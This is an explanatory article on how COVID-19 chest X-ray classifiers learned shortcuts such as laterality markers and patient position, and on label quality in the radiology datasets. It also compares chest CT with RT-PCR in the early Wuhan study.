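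Saliency maps can mislead, however. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built networks with known shortcuts, such as a hospital tag pasted onto the hand X-rays of all the youngest children in a bone-age dataset. The maps revealed the tag when the researchers already suspected it and looked at an image that contained it. They worked less well for a blurred background, and they sometimes highlighted a shortcut that the network didn't use. In a study with 200 participants, no explanation method helped people who had not been told what to look for. Expected Gradients derives directly from Integrated Gradients, one of the methods tested.

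The Washington team tested their maps on 100 images that the network had classified as negative. Replacing the 10% of pixels that the maps ranked as most important changed the network's output more than replacing random pixels did. This suggests that the maps identify pixels that affect the output, but the test didn't isolate the effect of the letters or the corners.

### Redrawn X-rays

The team next used CycleGAN, which trains networks to convert one kind of image into another. One network learns to redraw uninfected patients' X-rays to resemble infected patients' X-rays, and another learns the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones, while the redrawing networks learn to produce images that these two misclassify as real. The training also penalises any difference between an original image and the version that has gone through both conversions,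 which discourages needless changes.

Both lungs became paler or darker in the redrawn images, as expected if the method had found signs of pneumonia. But the networks also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders, which depends partly on how the patient was positioned.

CycleGAN can show differences between the two groups of images that a diagnostic network doesn't use. The team therefore tested their diagnostic networks on the redrawn images. Measured against the patients' original labels, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for the Cohen–NIH networks and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the Spanish ones. The networks mostly classified the images by their redrawn diagnosis, so the changes must include most of what the networks rely on. The test can't separate the contribution of the lungs from that of the markers, because CycleGAN changed both at once.

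### Swapped markers and moved shoulders

The strongest evidence in the study comes from changing one feature at a time. The team swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. For the uninfected patient, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. For the infected patient, the odds fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1, which is still a confident positive. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image, and at most four of them had as large an effect.

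The team also tested the effect of the patient's position. In the COVID-19 images, the shoulders tended to reach the top edge of the picture, and in the others they were slightly lower. When the team copied an uninfected patient's collarbones and shoulders into the top corners, the estimated odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold, although the probability stayed below 1%.

One or two striking examples would be weak evidence, so DeGrave also reports both experiments on random samples of 20 X-rays from the Spanish dataset. In every X-ray, the targeted change moved the score more than random patches did on average. This is good evidence that the networks used the markers and the position of the shoulders, and it doesn't depend on a saliency map being accurate.

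The experiment provides limited evidence on whether hospitals should rely on saliency maps. The team concludes that explainable AI, the family of methods that includes these maps, should be a prerequisite for clinical use. This is reasonable for an audit of many images. Several developers of COVID-19 models had published one to three maps each and noted no shortcuts, and Janizek warns in the Allen School article that a system can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays.

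Using a map to decide whether to trust one particular answer is different from using maps to audit a network. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH's X-rays to detect various chest findings and tested them on images from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. They measured how much each map concentrated on the chest and checked whether this separated correct positive results from false ones. For their DenseNet-121 on the NIH's images, this measure had an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing, while the network's own confidence had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the maps to the confidence score improved error detection by no more than 0.011 at any site, and made it worse for one network in Hanoi. They didn't use Expected Gradients maps, so the result doesn't refute the Washington audit,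 but it gives doctors little reason to trust an answer because its map looks sensible.

### Shortcuts that still work at the next hospital

The external test could expose only the shortcuts that stopped working on the other dataset. X-rays taken from the front make up 58% of the BIMCV images and 5% of PadChest. A network that used only the view would have an AUC of about 0.77 on the Spanish dataset. (For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.) In the Cohen–NIH dataset, the frontal view is more common among the uninfected, so the same network would score about 0.43 there and the external test would expose the shortcut.

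Women are under-represented among the COVID-19 images in both datasets, by nearly the same margin. A network that recognised only the patient's sex would score about 0.54 on either one, so the external test would not reveal the problem. When the team trained networks of the same design to predict sex or X-ray view, every AUC was 0.949 or higher, including on the other dataset. Shoulder position was also related to the diagnosis in the same way in both datasets.

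The team concludes that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease, since half of it disappeared on new patients and shortcuts probably account for part of the rest. They measured the loss but not how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts, so "minority" is a judgement. Sex alone can't account for much of an external AUC of 0.76. Position might account for more, but the team didn't measure how much.

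### Attempts at a remedy

The preprint by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) ended with recommendations. In the published version, the team also tested some remedies, and the simple ones failed. Randomly flipping and rotating the training images changed the external AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the Cohen–NIH networks and from 0.70 to 0.69 for the Spanish ones, but neither change was statistically significant. Cropping every image to its central 75%, which removes most of the printed text, didn't help either. The swaps had shown that the networks used the text, so they most likely switched to other shortcuts without it.

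Other methods penalise a network for learning features that reveal an image's source. The team argues that this can't work when the source and the diagnosis coincide, because removing one removes the other. But Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022) tried it on COVIDx in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*. In the best case it raised the AUC on X-rays from Chinese hospitals by 0.13, so a penalty can help even when the data are badly confounded.

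Adding random noise to the training images also helped in some cases. Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, trained a network on 509 BIMCV and PadChest images to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias. With noise, its external AUC rose from 0.827 to 0.879. When they drew the two classes from less similar sources, such as a German hospital and the NIH, the noise still helped but a large gap remained. (Their external test images of COVID-19 and of other pneumonias also came from different collections, so a shortcut could have raised those scores too.)

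The Washington team had the most success with better data. They built a third dataset from the same BIMCV COVID-19 images and 3,086 X-rays of 2,327 uninfected patients at the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the PadChest pairing. Networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.79 on their own held-out images and 0.80 on the Cohen–NIH dataset, significantly better than the 0.70 with the PadChest pairing. The maps improved in 19 of the 21 images compared, although some still highlighted shortcuts.

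An AUC of 0.79 was low compared with those of models published in 2020, but it predicted the external result, which 0.995 did not. The external AUC of 0.80 may slightly overstate the networks' performance, because the Cohen–NIH images still come from separate sources and the COVID-19 cases among them tend to be easy to see.

### Shortcuts in contrast and sharpness

Cropping doesn't remove differences in contrast and sharpness, which come from the X-ray machine, its settings and the software that processes the picture. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found a way to look for these differences in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

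The researchers took 46,894 normal X-rays from a Boston hospital, split them at random into two halves, and altered the contrast of one half. Then they trained a network to tell the halves apart. None of the patients had a recorded finding, so the network could learn only contrast. They trained a second network the same way on sharpness and called the two networks "shortcut detectives".

Each detective network had to pass two tests on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. It should not have been able to separate the two groups on the unaltered images, and the AUCs across five network designs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. When the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's images, the detective for that property separated the groups perfectly, as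 expected.

| Dataset | Sharpness detective, AUC | Contrast detective, AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV, both classes | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, a large American collection | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Although a detective is not trained to recognize COVID-19, on COVIDx it ranks an infected patient above an uninfected one more than four times out of five. On the three datasets curated by medical professionals, the detectives did about as badly as on the clean Detroit images. Zhang and colleagues also trained two diagnostic models on similar numbers of images. The model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three curated datasets. The model trained in Detroit had an AUC of 0.78 on its own images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same three datasets. This is close to the Washington team's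 result with BIMCV, from different patients and a much larger training set.

The detectives test only contrast and sharpness, so a dataset could pass and still let a model infer the diagnosis from the patients' position or age.

### Rebuilt networks and released ones

The Washington team trained all its networks itself. For COVID-Net, it adapted someone else's open-source copy of the design and used its own mixture of images, so COVID-Net's developers could fairly object that the team never tested their model.

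Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tested COVID-Net CXR-2 itself, using its downloaded weights. Its developers had reported a sensitivity of 95.5%. On 600 BIMCV images, half of them from infected patients, it detected 41% of the infections, and 55% of its positive results were correct, which means it also flagged about a third of the uninfected patients. Some of the infected patients probably had clear lungs, but four other networks that Dhont and colleagues trained on BIMCV images detected between 59% and 71% of the infections in the same test, so difficult cases don't explain the whole shortfall.

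Dhont and colleagues then swapped the sources of the two classes. They trained the four networks on infected patients from COVIDx and uninfected ones from BIMCV, and tested them on infected patients from BIMCV and uninfected ones from COVIDx. The networks detected between 4% and 8% of the infections. When the researchers blacked out everything outside the lungs, the networks trained on COVIDx still did very well on COVIDx test images and poorly on BIMCV ones. The researchers attribute this bias to overall pixel values, which fits what the detectives found, and not to text.

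Neither study shows what happened to patients. In the Allen School article, DeGrave says that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors had PCR tests and hospitals fear liability. Several hospitals had reportedly deployed COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. Some developers trained on private hospital data in which the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same place. The Washington team had no access to those images, so its results are only weak evidence about those models.

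### The same archives in 2026

Researchers still use the NIH's archive and PadChest, and mixing them remains risky. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2025 experiment in which a network identified almost perfectly which of four large archives, including these two, an image came from.

Shortcuts can also arise within a single archive. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) examines them in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest images and medical text. The study covered pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and an enlarged heart, not COVID-19. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain, which doesn't help identify patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

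The researchers left MedCLIP's image network unchanged and attached 17 simple classifiers to it, 16 at successive depths and one at the end. They tracked how confident the predictions became from layer to layer. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that a small object raises confidence in the late layers, while noise spread over the whole image raises it in the early ones. On the NIH's images, confidence about collapsed lungs rose late, as expected if the model was using chest drains as a shortcut. Among patients without a collapsed lung, those with a drain got more confident scores than those without. On PadChest, confidence about collapsed lungs rose early, which could reflect differences between two makes of X-ray machine. Confidence about enlarged hearts showed no such pattern.

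The evidence is suggestive at best. On the NIH's images, the AUC was only slightly higher for patients with drains (0.840) than for those without (0.812). Only four of the 82 collapsed lungs in the PadChest test set were imaged on one of the two makes of machine, and that machine's images also carried a letter R in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues say their results need careful interpretation.

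The researchers also found errors in the archives, including a skull X-ray that PadChest lists with lung diseases. Of five NIH images they inspected by eye, three were labeled "no drain" although a drain was visible. Wrong labels like these also make classifiers harder to correct. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) proposes correcting a classifier's confidence separately for patients with and without a drain, which requires knowing who has one.

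## Radiologists' labels and how often readers disagree

COVID-19 labels are harder to check than labels for a chest drain, which anyone who looks closely at an X-ray can usually see. Even an expert may not be able to tell from the image whether the patient is infected. Two collections from the pandemic document their labels better than most. In RICORD, radiologists graded each X-ray by its appearance. BIMCV-COVID-19+, the Valencian collection that supplied the Washington team's data on infected patients, has laboratory results for every patient and labels that a program extracted from radiologists' written reports.

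### RICORD: three readers and a majority vote

In April 2020 the RSNA asked hospitals around the world for COVID-19 images. It chose four sites for the first release, in Turkey, the United States, Canada and Brazil, partly because they already had data-sharing agreements with it. Tsai, Simpson and colleagues (2021) describe a release of 240 CT scans and 1,000 X-rays in *The RSNA International COVID-19 Open Radiology Database (RICORD)*. (The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the files, counts 998 X-rays.) One of the four sites sent no X-rays and two others supplied 924 of the 1,000, so the X-rays are less international than the collection's name suggests.

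All the X-rays come from 361 patients diagnosed with COVID-19 by RT-PCR, an antibody test or the hospital's own clinical criteria. Three radiologists with five to eight years of experience graded each X-ray using a version of Simpson and colleagues' four categories for CT, from typical of COVID-19 to negative for pneumonia. Unless the X-ray was negative, they also recorded whether the disease looked mild, moderate or severe, based on how many lung regions it affected.

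The three readers couldn't see one another's grades, and a grade that at least two of them chose became the label. If all three chose different grades, one of two senior radiologists decided after seeing their grades, so that decision wasn't an independent fourth reading. The label doesn't show whether the readers were unanimous or split two to one, and the article's main text doesn't report how often they agreed.

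RICORD also lacks X-rays of uninfected patients. Tsai and colleagues wanted to release the COVID-19 cases quickly and noted that other public collections already had X-rays of other conditions. They planned to add uninfected patients from the same hospitals later, and suggested that developers use data from the RSNA's 2018 pneumonia challenge in the meantime. COVIDx had taken its uninfected patients from the same data, so a developer who did this would introduce the same shortcut despite RICORD's careful grading.

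### BIMCV: a program that reads the reports

de la Iglesia Vayá, Saborit and colleagues (2020), in *BIMCV COVID-19+*, started from laboratory records. They found everyone in the Valencian public health system with a positive RT-PCR or antibody test between 26 February and 18 April 2020, and collected all the chest images of those patients from the same period. The first release covered 1,311 patients at 11 hospitals.

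The labels came from the reports that radiologists had written during ordinary care. A neural network processed the Spanish text and assigned labels from a set of 336 findings, diagnoses and locations. The team had first developed the network for PadChest, then added two labels, "COVID-19" for high suspicion and "COVID-19 uncertain" for low suspicion. They labelled 724 sentences by hand to train it on these. Radiologists looked again at only ten images for labelling, on which a team outlined the diseased areas.

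The network classified sentences from radiology reports fairly well. The team tested it on 64 new sentences that mentioned COVID-19, all from patients in a companion collection who had tested negative. It found 25 of the 27 sentences in which the radiologist thought the image fitted COVID-19 and 11 of the 13 that expressed low suspicion. This test measured only how well the network identified the radiologist's opinion, not whether that opinion was correct. In those 27 cases, the radiologist thought the image fitted COVID-19 but the laboratory result was negative, so either another disease looked like COVID-19 or the swab missed an infection, which the next section discusses.

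The laboratory results come in a separate file with dates, which matter because an infected patient can test negative at first. De la Iglesia Vayá and colleagues describe a man in his thirties who had an X-ray on 17 March. The radiologist reported patches in both lungs, mostly in the lower lobes, and suspected COVID-19. His swabs were negative that day and the next, his antibody tests were positive on 19 March, and a third swab was positive on 20 March. A developer who used only the swab from the day of the X-ray would have labelled him uninfected.

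Treating every image in the collection as positive causes the opposite mistake. The average gap between an image and the nearest test was five days, but for some images the test came up to 50 days later. An X-ray taken seven weeks before a positive swab almost certainly shows the lungs of someone who hadn't yet caught the virus. The collection includes the dates, so developers who check them can remove such images.

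Reports also leave things out, because radiologists write them for the doctor treating the patient. "Unchanged" was one of the most common labels, with 494 appearances. That is enough for a doctor who has the previous day's report, but a network can learn very little from it about the current image. The image labels that the team added distinguish only frontal views from side views, and don't record whether the patient was standing or lying down. The patient's position was one of the main shortcuts in the Cohen collection. Developers may be able to work it out from the DICOM header.

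### Measuring agreement with kappa

If two radiologists give the same image different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers therefore have several people read the same images and count how often the readers agree. For example, two radiologists might each label the same 100 X-rays as typical of COVID-19 or not.

| | Reader B: typical | Reader B: not typical | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
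| Reader A: typical | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reader A: not typical | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 75 of the 100, but some of this would happen by luck. Reader A calls 50% of the images typical and reader B 55%. If both assigned their answers at random at these rates, they would both say "typical" for 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of the images and both say "not typical" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5%, which makes 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers covered:

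κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *A head-to-head comparison of the intra- and interobserver agreement*, a study of two CT grading systems, classifies 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect.

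Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the same readers had both said "typical" for 65 images and "not typical" for 10, and had disagreed on the other 25 as before, split 10 and 15, they would still have agreed on 75. But chance agreement would have been 65%, and kappa would have been only 0.29. Comparing kappas from collections with very different patients is therefore risky.

For more than two readers, researchers use Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of readers. When the answers form a scale, they may use a weighted kappa or an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which count close answers as partial agreement. These two measures usually give higher values than plain kappa for the same readings.

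### What the studies found

In 2021 the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), the Valencian research foundation FISABIO and the RSNA held a contest in detecting COVID-19 on X-rays. *The 2021 SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA Machine Learning COVID-19 Challenge* (Lakhani, Mongan and colleagues, 2023) describes its 10,178 images, of which 1,000 came from RICORD and the rest from BIMCV. The uninfected patients also came from BIMCV, which reduces the problem with COVIDx, where infected and uninfected patients mostly came from different sources.

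Twenty-two radiologists, three of them still in training, graded the images with the same four categories as RICORD, using written instructions and example cases. Patches towards the outer edges of both lungs, or spread throughout both, were classed as typical. Patches in only one lung, or mainly in the upper lungs, were indeterminate. Pneumonia confined to one lobe, a mass, or fluid around the lungs without pneumonia was atypical. An X-ray with no patches was negative.

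Before starting, each of the 22 radiologists graded 25 practice X-rays and had to match at least 60% of the grades given by one experienced chest radiologist. All of them passed. Their median agreement was 86% (interquartile range 64% to 91%), and the intraclass correlation coefficient was 0.70. After that, only one radiologist graded each image, which Lakhani and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

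The Dutch Radiological Society developed a CT scale called CO-RADS, which runs from 1 (very low suspicion of COVID-19 in the lungs) to 5 (very high). Grade 1 covers normal scans and findings that clearly don't come from an infection, grade 2 covers findings typical of other infections, and grade 3 covers findings that could be COVID-19 or something else. Two studies tested the scale on symptomatic patients. *CO-RADS* (Prokop, van Everdingen and colleagues, 2020) used scans from people who came to an emergency department with suspected COVID-19. *Diagnostic accuracy and interobserver variability of CO-RADS* (Bellini, Panvini and colleagues, 2021) used more readers and a larger group of patients, a smaller share of whom were infected.

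| | Prokop and colleagues | Bellini and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 105 | 572 |
| Share infected | 50% | 25% |
| Readers | 8 | 12 |
| Fleiss' kappa, whole scale | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Fleiss' kappa, grade 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Fleiss' kappa, grade 5 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| AUC for infection | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Agreement was moderate in both studies and best at the ends of the scale. In the Dutch study, kappa was 0.36 for grade 2 and 0.31 for grade 3, but most disagreements were small. When Prokop and colleagues compared each reader with the median of the other seven, 68% of the grades matched exactly and another 28% were one step away. More than half of these one-step differences were between grades 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5, so a developer can remove them by merging each pair. Differences around grade 3, however, can change whether an image counts as COVID-19 at all.

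*Inter-observer Variability in the Analysis of CO-RADS Classification for COVID-19 Patients*, a third study of the scale, found better agreement. Three radiologists agreed almost perfectly on the scans of 630 people with positive swabs, and less specialised doctors agreed less well. The study is weak evidence that agreement would be as high in hospitals in general, because it had only three radiologists and no uninfected patients.

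Readers can also agree with one another and still be poor at detecting the disease. *Comparison of the RSNA chest CT classification system and CO-RADS system* reports good agreement (ICC 0.77) among three readers using the RSNA's four grades, but these readers called the scans of only 47% to 49% of the infected patients typical. Their agreement mainly shows that the definition of "typical" was clear enough to apply consistently.

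### Random and systematic errors

Random and systematic label errors affect a model differently. A random error has nothing to do with the image, as when a tired reader clicks the wrong button. A systematic error follows a pattern, so similar images get the same wrong label. Having more readers label each image helps mostly with random errors. If each of three readers independently gets a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if all three make the same mistake about the same kind of image, the majority label is wrong too.

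Random errors do surprisingly little harm in training when there are enough images. Take a group of similar-looking X-rays, a share p of which show the disease, and suppose that each label has a probability e of being flipped. The share with a positive label is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a group in which 90% of the X-rays show the disease will have positive labels on 82% of them, and a group in which 20% show it will have positive labels on 26%. The gap narrows, but the groups stay in the same order and on the same sides of 50%, so a network that learned these shares exactly would rank patients as well as one trained on perfect labels. This is the main argument that large models can tolerate some label noise. It assumes there are enough images for the errors to average out, and a few hundred are not enough. A network with millions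 of weights can memorise the wrong labels in a small collection.

Random errors in test labels make a model look worse than it is. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 95% of the time will match only 86% of the labels, and a perfect model will match 90%. A model that scores 98% on a large test set with 10% label errors can't be doing so by recognising the disease. Either the test images were also in its training data, or the errors aren't random and it has learned them.

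Systematic labeling errors don't average out, because the network can learn the pattern behind them, and more images with the same errors only reinforce it. These errors often raise the test score, since the model makes the same mistakes as the test labels. The grades in the 2021 contest show how large the effect can be if a developer uses an image's appearance as a label for infection.

| Grade | X-rays of infected patients | X-rays of uninfected patients |
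| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | 4,470 (56%) | 359 (17%) |
| Indeterminate | 1,365 (17%) | 387 (18%) |
| Atypical | 446 (6%) | 365 (17%) |
| Negative | 1,757 (22%) | 1,029 (48%) |
| Total | 8,038 | 2,140 |

A model that reproduced every one of these grades, with "typical" counted as COVID-19, would have a sensitivity and specificity of 100% against the radiologists' labels, but 56% and 83% against the laboratory results. The contest's organisers explicitly asked for the appearance of the X-ray, but anyone can download the files and relabel "typical" as COVID-19.

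Disagreement among readers also makes it harder to judge a program that grades scans. Lessmann and Sánchez (2021) tested one that assigns CO-RADS grades and found that its weighted kappa with eight human readers averaged 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the readers don't agree perfectly with one another either, a fair test would compare that figure with the weighted kappa among the readers themselves.

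### Circular labels

A label is circular when someone decides from the image alone that the patient has COVID-19 and the model then has to predict that decision from the same image. The model's accuracy then measures only its agreement with the reader. Roberts and colleagues found that in four of the 61 papers they reviewed, the researchers had assigned the diagnosis from the images. They judged that most of the papers using public datasets had an unclear risk of bias in their labels, because the developers had simply accepted the diagnoses that came with the datasets.

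Circularity can also be partial. Prokop and colleagues scored their readers first against RT-PCR and then against the hospital's clinical diagnosis, which added patients with negative swabs whose doctors believed they had COVID-19. The AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.95. Some of those patients were probably infected, so the clinical diagnosis may well be closer to the truth than RT-PCR. But the doctors had probably seen the CT scan, and readers' scores for a scan will agree better with a diagnosis that the scan helped to make. The study's results don't show which explanation accounts for the rise. RICORD has a little of the same problem, since it accepted patients with only a clinical diagnosis.

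The test result can also influence the radiologist's report. A radiologist who sees a faint haze will be inclined to call it COVID-19 if they know the patient's swab was positive, but might attribute it to a shallow breath if the swab was negative. A program that takes its labels from the reports will then label two similar images differently. The network isn't given the swab result, so it either fails on such images or learns some other difference between them, perhaps a shortcut.

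This probably affects some BIMCV images more than others. De la Iglesia Vayá and colleagues write that hospitals took most of the images before diagnosis, so the radiologist often couldn't have known the result. But patients had 1.9 imaging studies on average, and one had 15 in just over two weeks. The radiologist would almost certainly have known the result by the later studies. A developer can reduce the problem by using only images from before the first positive test.

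CO-RADS has a separate grade, 6, for any patient who already has a positive RT-PCR, whatever the scan looks like. In the Dutch study, the readers didn't know the test results and used only the ordinary grades. But a developer who collected CO-RADS grades from a hospital's routine reports and counted 6 as the most suspicious appearance would be training the network on the swab result. In four other papers in Roberts and colleagues' review, the people who measured features in the images already knew the patients' outcomes, which can bias the measurements in the same way.

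### Automatic labels in the large archives

Most neural networks for chest X-rays are still trained on archives whose labels were extracted from radiology reports by a program. The 2025 review *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* checked the labels in two of these archives, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital. Two radiologists looked at 120 images from each archive, 20 for each of six labels, and said whether they agreed with the label. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each archive. For pneumonia, the two radiologists agreed with 45% and 40% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and with 35% and 15% in CheXpert.

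Some of the rejected labels reflect ordinary disagreement between readers, since the two radiologists gave different verdicts on about one image in five. Most were errors by the program that labelled the images from their reports. In 61 of the 71 Boston images where at least one radiologist rejected the label, the original report was consistent with the radiologist's reading. In one case, the report described no signs of pneumonia, but the program labelled the image as pneumonia because the word appeared in the report. This error is systematic because it happens whenever a doctor orders an X-ray to rule out pneumonia and the radiologist rules it out.

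The figures probably overstate the errors in the archives as a whole. The sample had as many images labelled with a collapsed lung as images labelled normal, but normal images are far more common in the archives, and the radiologists accepted between 75% and 85% of the normal labels. Two readers and 240 images are too few to give a precise error rate, but the audit does show that labels for pneumonia, the finding closest to COVID-19, are among the least reliable.

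Networks can still learn from such labels. The review's researchers trained seven network designs on the NIH's archive, whose labels came from English reports, and tested them on PadChest, whose labels came from Spanish reports through a different program. The AUC, averaged over six findings, ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 on PadChest and from 0.87 to 0.92 on the NIH's own test images. The networks can't have scored this well on PadChest by reproducing the NIH program's mistakes, because the Spanish program would have had to make the same ones. But on Stanford's images the same networks scored between 0.48 and 0.54, about as good as guessing. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of Stanford's labels from the effects of differences in patients, machines and image processing.

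The review concludes that automatic labels are "adequate for scale but inadequate as a clinical reference standard", which is a good reason to have radiologists label the test images first. In the 2021 contest, 22 radiologists graded about 10,000 X-rays, with one reading per image. With the same number of readings, they could have graded 7,000 training images once and 1,000 test images three times, leaving out about 2,000 images.

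## Chest CT compared with RT-PCR in Wuhan, early 2020

A developer who doesn't trust radiologists' readings can take labels from RT-PCR instead. A swab result doesn't depend on how anyone reads the image, but swabs miss some infections, and in early 2020 nobody knew how many. In one of the largest early studies, *Correlation of chest CT and RT-PCR testing for coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, Ai, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the two tests in 1,014 patients. CT seemed to be the better test, and they concluded that it could be a primary tool for finding COVID-19 in epidemic areas.

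### The two-by-two table

The patients came to Tongji Hospital in Wuhan with suspected COVID-19 between 6 January and 6 February 2020, and each had both a CT scan and a throat swab. The researchers found 1,049 such patients in the hospital's records and excluded 35 whose scan and swab were more than a week apart. Among the rest, the median gap was one day. Patients who had further swabs within three days of the first counted as positive if any result was positive. Two radiologists, with 12 and 3 years of experience, agreed on a reading of each scan. They knew the patient's symptoms and possible exposure to the virus, but not the swab results.

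| | RT-PCR positive | RT-PCR negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT positive | 580 | 308 | 888 |
| CT negative | 21 | 105 | 126 |
| Total | 601 | 413 | 1,014 |

With RT-PCR as the reference standard, CT had a sensitivity of 97% (580 of 601) and a specificity of 25% (105 of 413). Of the positive scans, 65% came from patients with a positive RT-PCR result. CT matched RT-PCR in 685 patients (68%). Labeling every patient as infected would have matched RT-PCR in 601, only 84 fewer, or 8% of the group.

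Specificity was low partly because the readers were looking for signs of viral pneumonia, which influenza can also cause, and January is influenza season. The researchers, who list the 888 positive scans as "consistent with viral pneumonia", acknowledge that this overlap produces false positives and argue that some are acceptable in an emergency.

### How people read the result

The RSNA, which publishes the journal *Radiology*, covered the study in a news item, *CT Provides Best Diagnosis for COVID-19*, reporting that CT had "outperformed lab testing". Roberts and colleagues wrote in their preprint that several studies had shown CT to be more sensitive than RT-PCR, and they hoped machine learning could improve on RT-PCR's accuracy.

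CT was positive in 88% of the patients and RT-PCR in 59%. These are positive rates, which include any false positives, so a test that was positive for everyone would have a rate of 100%. CT is the more sensitive test only if enough of the 308 patients with a positive scan and a negative swab were really infected.

Ai and colleagues therefore looked at those 308 patients again and classed 147 as highly likely to have COVID-19, 103 as probable and 58 as uncertain. (The abstract misprints 147 as 103.) Highly likely cases had symptoms, typical CT features and visible change between scans. Probable cases had the same symptoms and features but no change, or no second scan. If the 250 highly likely and probable cases count as infected, CT has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 64%, and RT-PCR detects 601 of 851 infections, or 71%.

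This reclassification is circular because only patients with a positive CT scan could be among the 250. The 105 patients with a negative swab and a clear scan could not be reclassified, so reclassifying the others could only make CT look better. Changes between scans are also weak evidence of COVID-19, since other pneumonias spread and heal too.

The patients who had several swabs provide better evidence. Fifteen of them tested negative and then, at least four days later, positive. In 14 of the 15, a scan had shown typical features before the positive swab or at about the same time. So CT picked up infections that a swab had missed, but these 15 patients, who all eventually tested positive, don't show how many of the other 308 were infected.

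### Objections

In *Chest CT and Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (April 2020), Constantine Raptis and ten colleagues reviewed some of the most cited studies of chest CT for COVID-19 and concluded that they did not support CT as a diagnostic test. The studies' faults were biased patient groups, confounding and poor design, according to Imaging Technology News (2020). The reviewers wanted doctors to reserve CT for complications and suspected cases of other diseases, according to Medical Xpress' *AJR review of COVID-19 studies cautions against chest CT for coronavirus diagnosis* (2020).

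Patient selection is a serious problem in the Wuhan study, and China's official case definitions suggest a possible cause. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists every version. Until 26 January, a patient needed signs of pneumonia on a chest image to count even as a suspected case. From 27 January, two of three clinical signs were enough, and pneumonia on an image was one of the three. If doctors at Tongji followed these rules when deciding whom to swab, many infected people with clear lungs never entered the study, and its sensitivity of 97% is much too high for infected people in general. Ai and colleagues don't describe how doctors chose patients for the swab, so the size of the effect is unknown. Sensitivity could be far lower, as Cochrane's pooled estimate of 56% in people without symptoms shows.

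The setting also affected how radiologists read the scans. Ai and colleagues write that radiologists at the centre of the outbreak were more likely to diagnose COVID-19 when they saw typical features. That raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, just as a lower operating threshold does for a program. *The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* lists studies from elsewhere that used the same reference standard. In 158 Italian patients, sensitivity was again 97%, but specificity was 56%. In 21 Japanese patients, sensitivity was between 67% and 83% and specificity between 80% and 93%, depending on the reading. The Japanese group is tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect from radiologists less ready to suspect COVID-19. *Diagnostic performance of chest CT in screening patients with suspected COVID-19 infection* studied a Western population and found that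 the sensitivity and specificity of general radiologists on the front line were both too low for CT to work as a stand-alone screening test.

Pooled estimates agree about sensitivity and disagree wildly about specificity.

| Pooled estimate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cochrane, first version (September 2020) | 86% | 18% |
| Cochrane, the 69 studies pooled later | 87% | 78% |
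| Meta-analysis of 20 studies | 91% | 71% |
| Meta-analysis cited in a clinical guideline | 94% | 37% |

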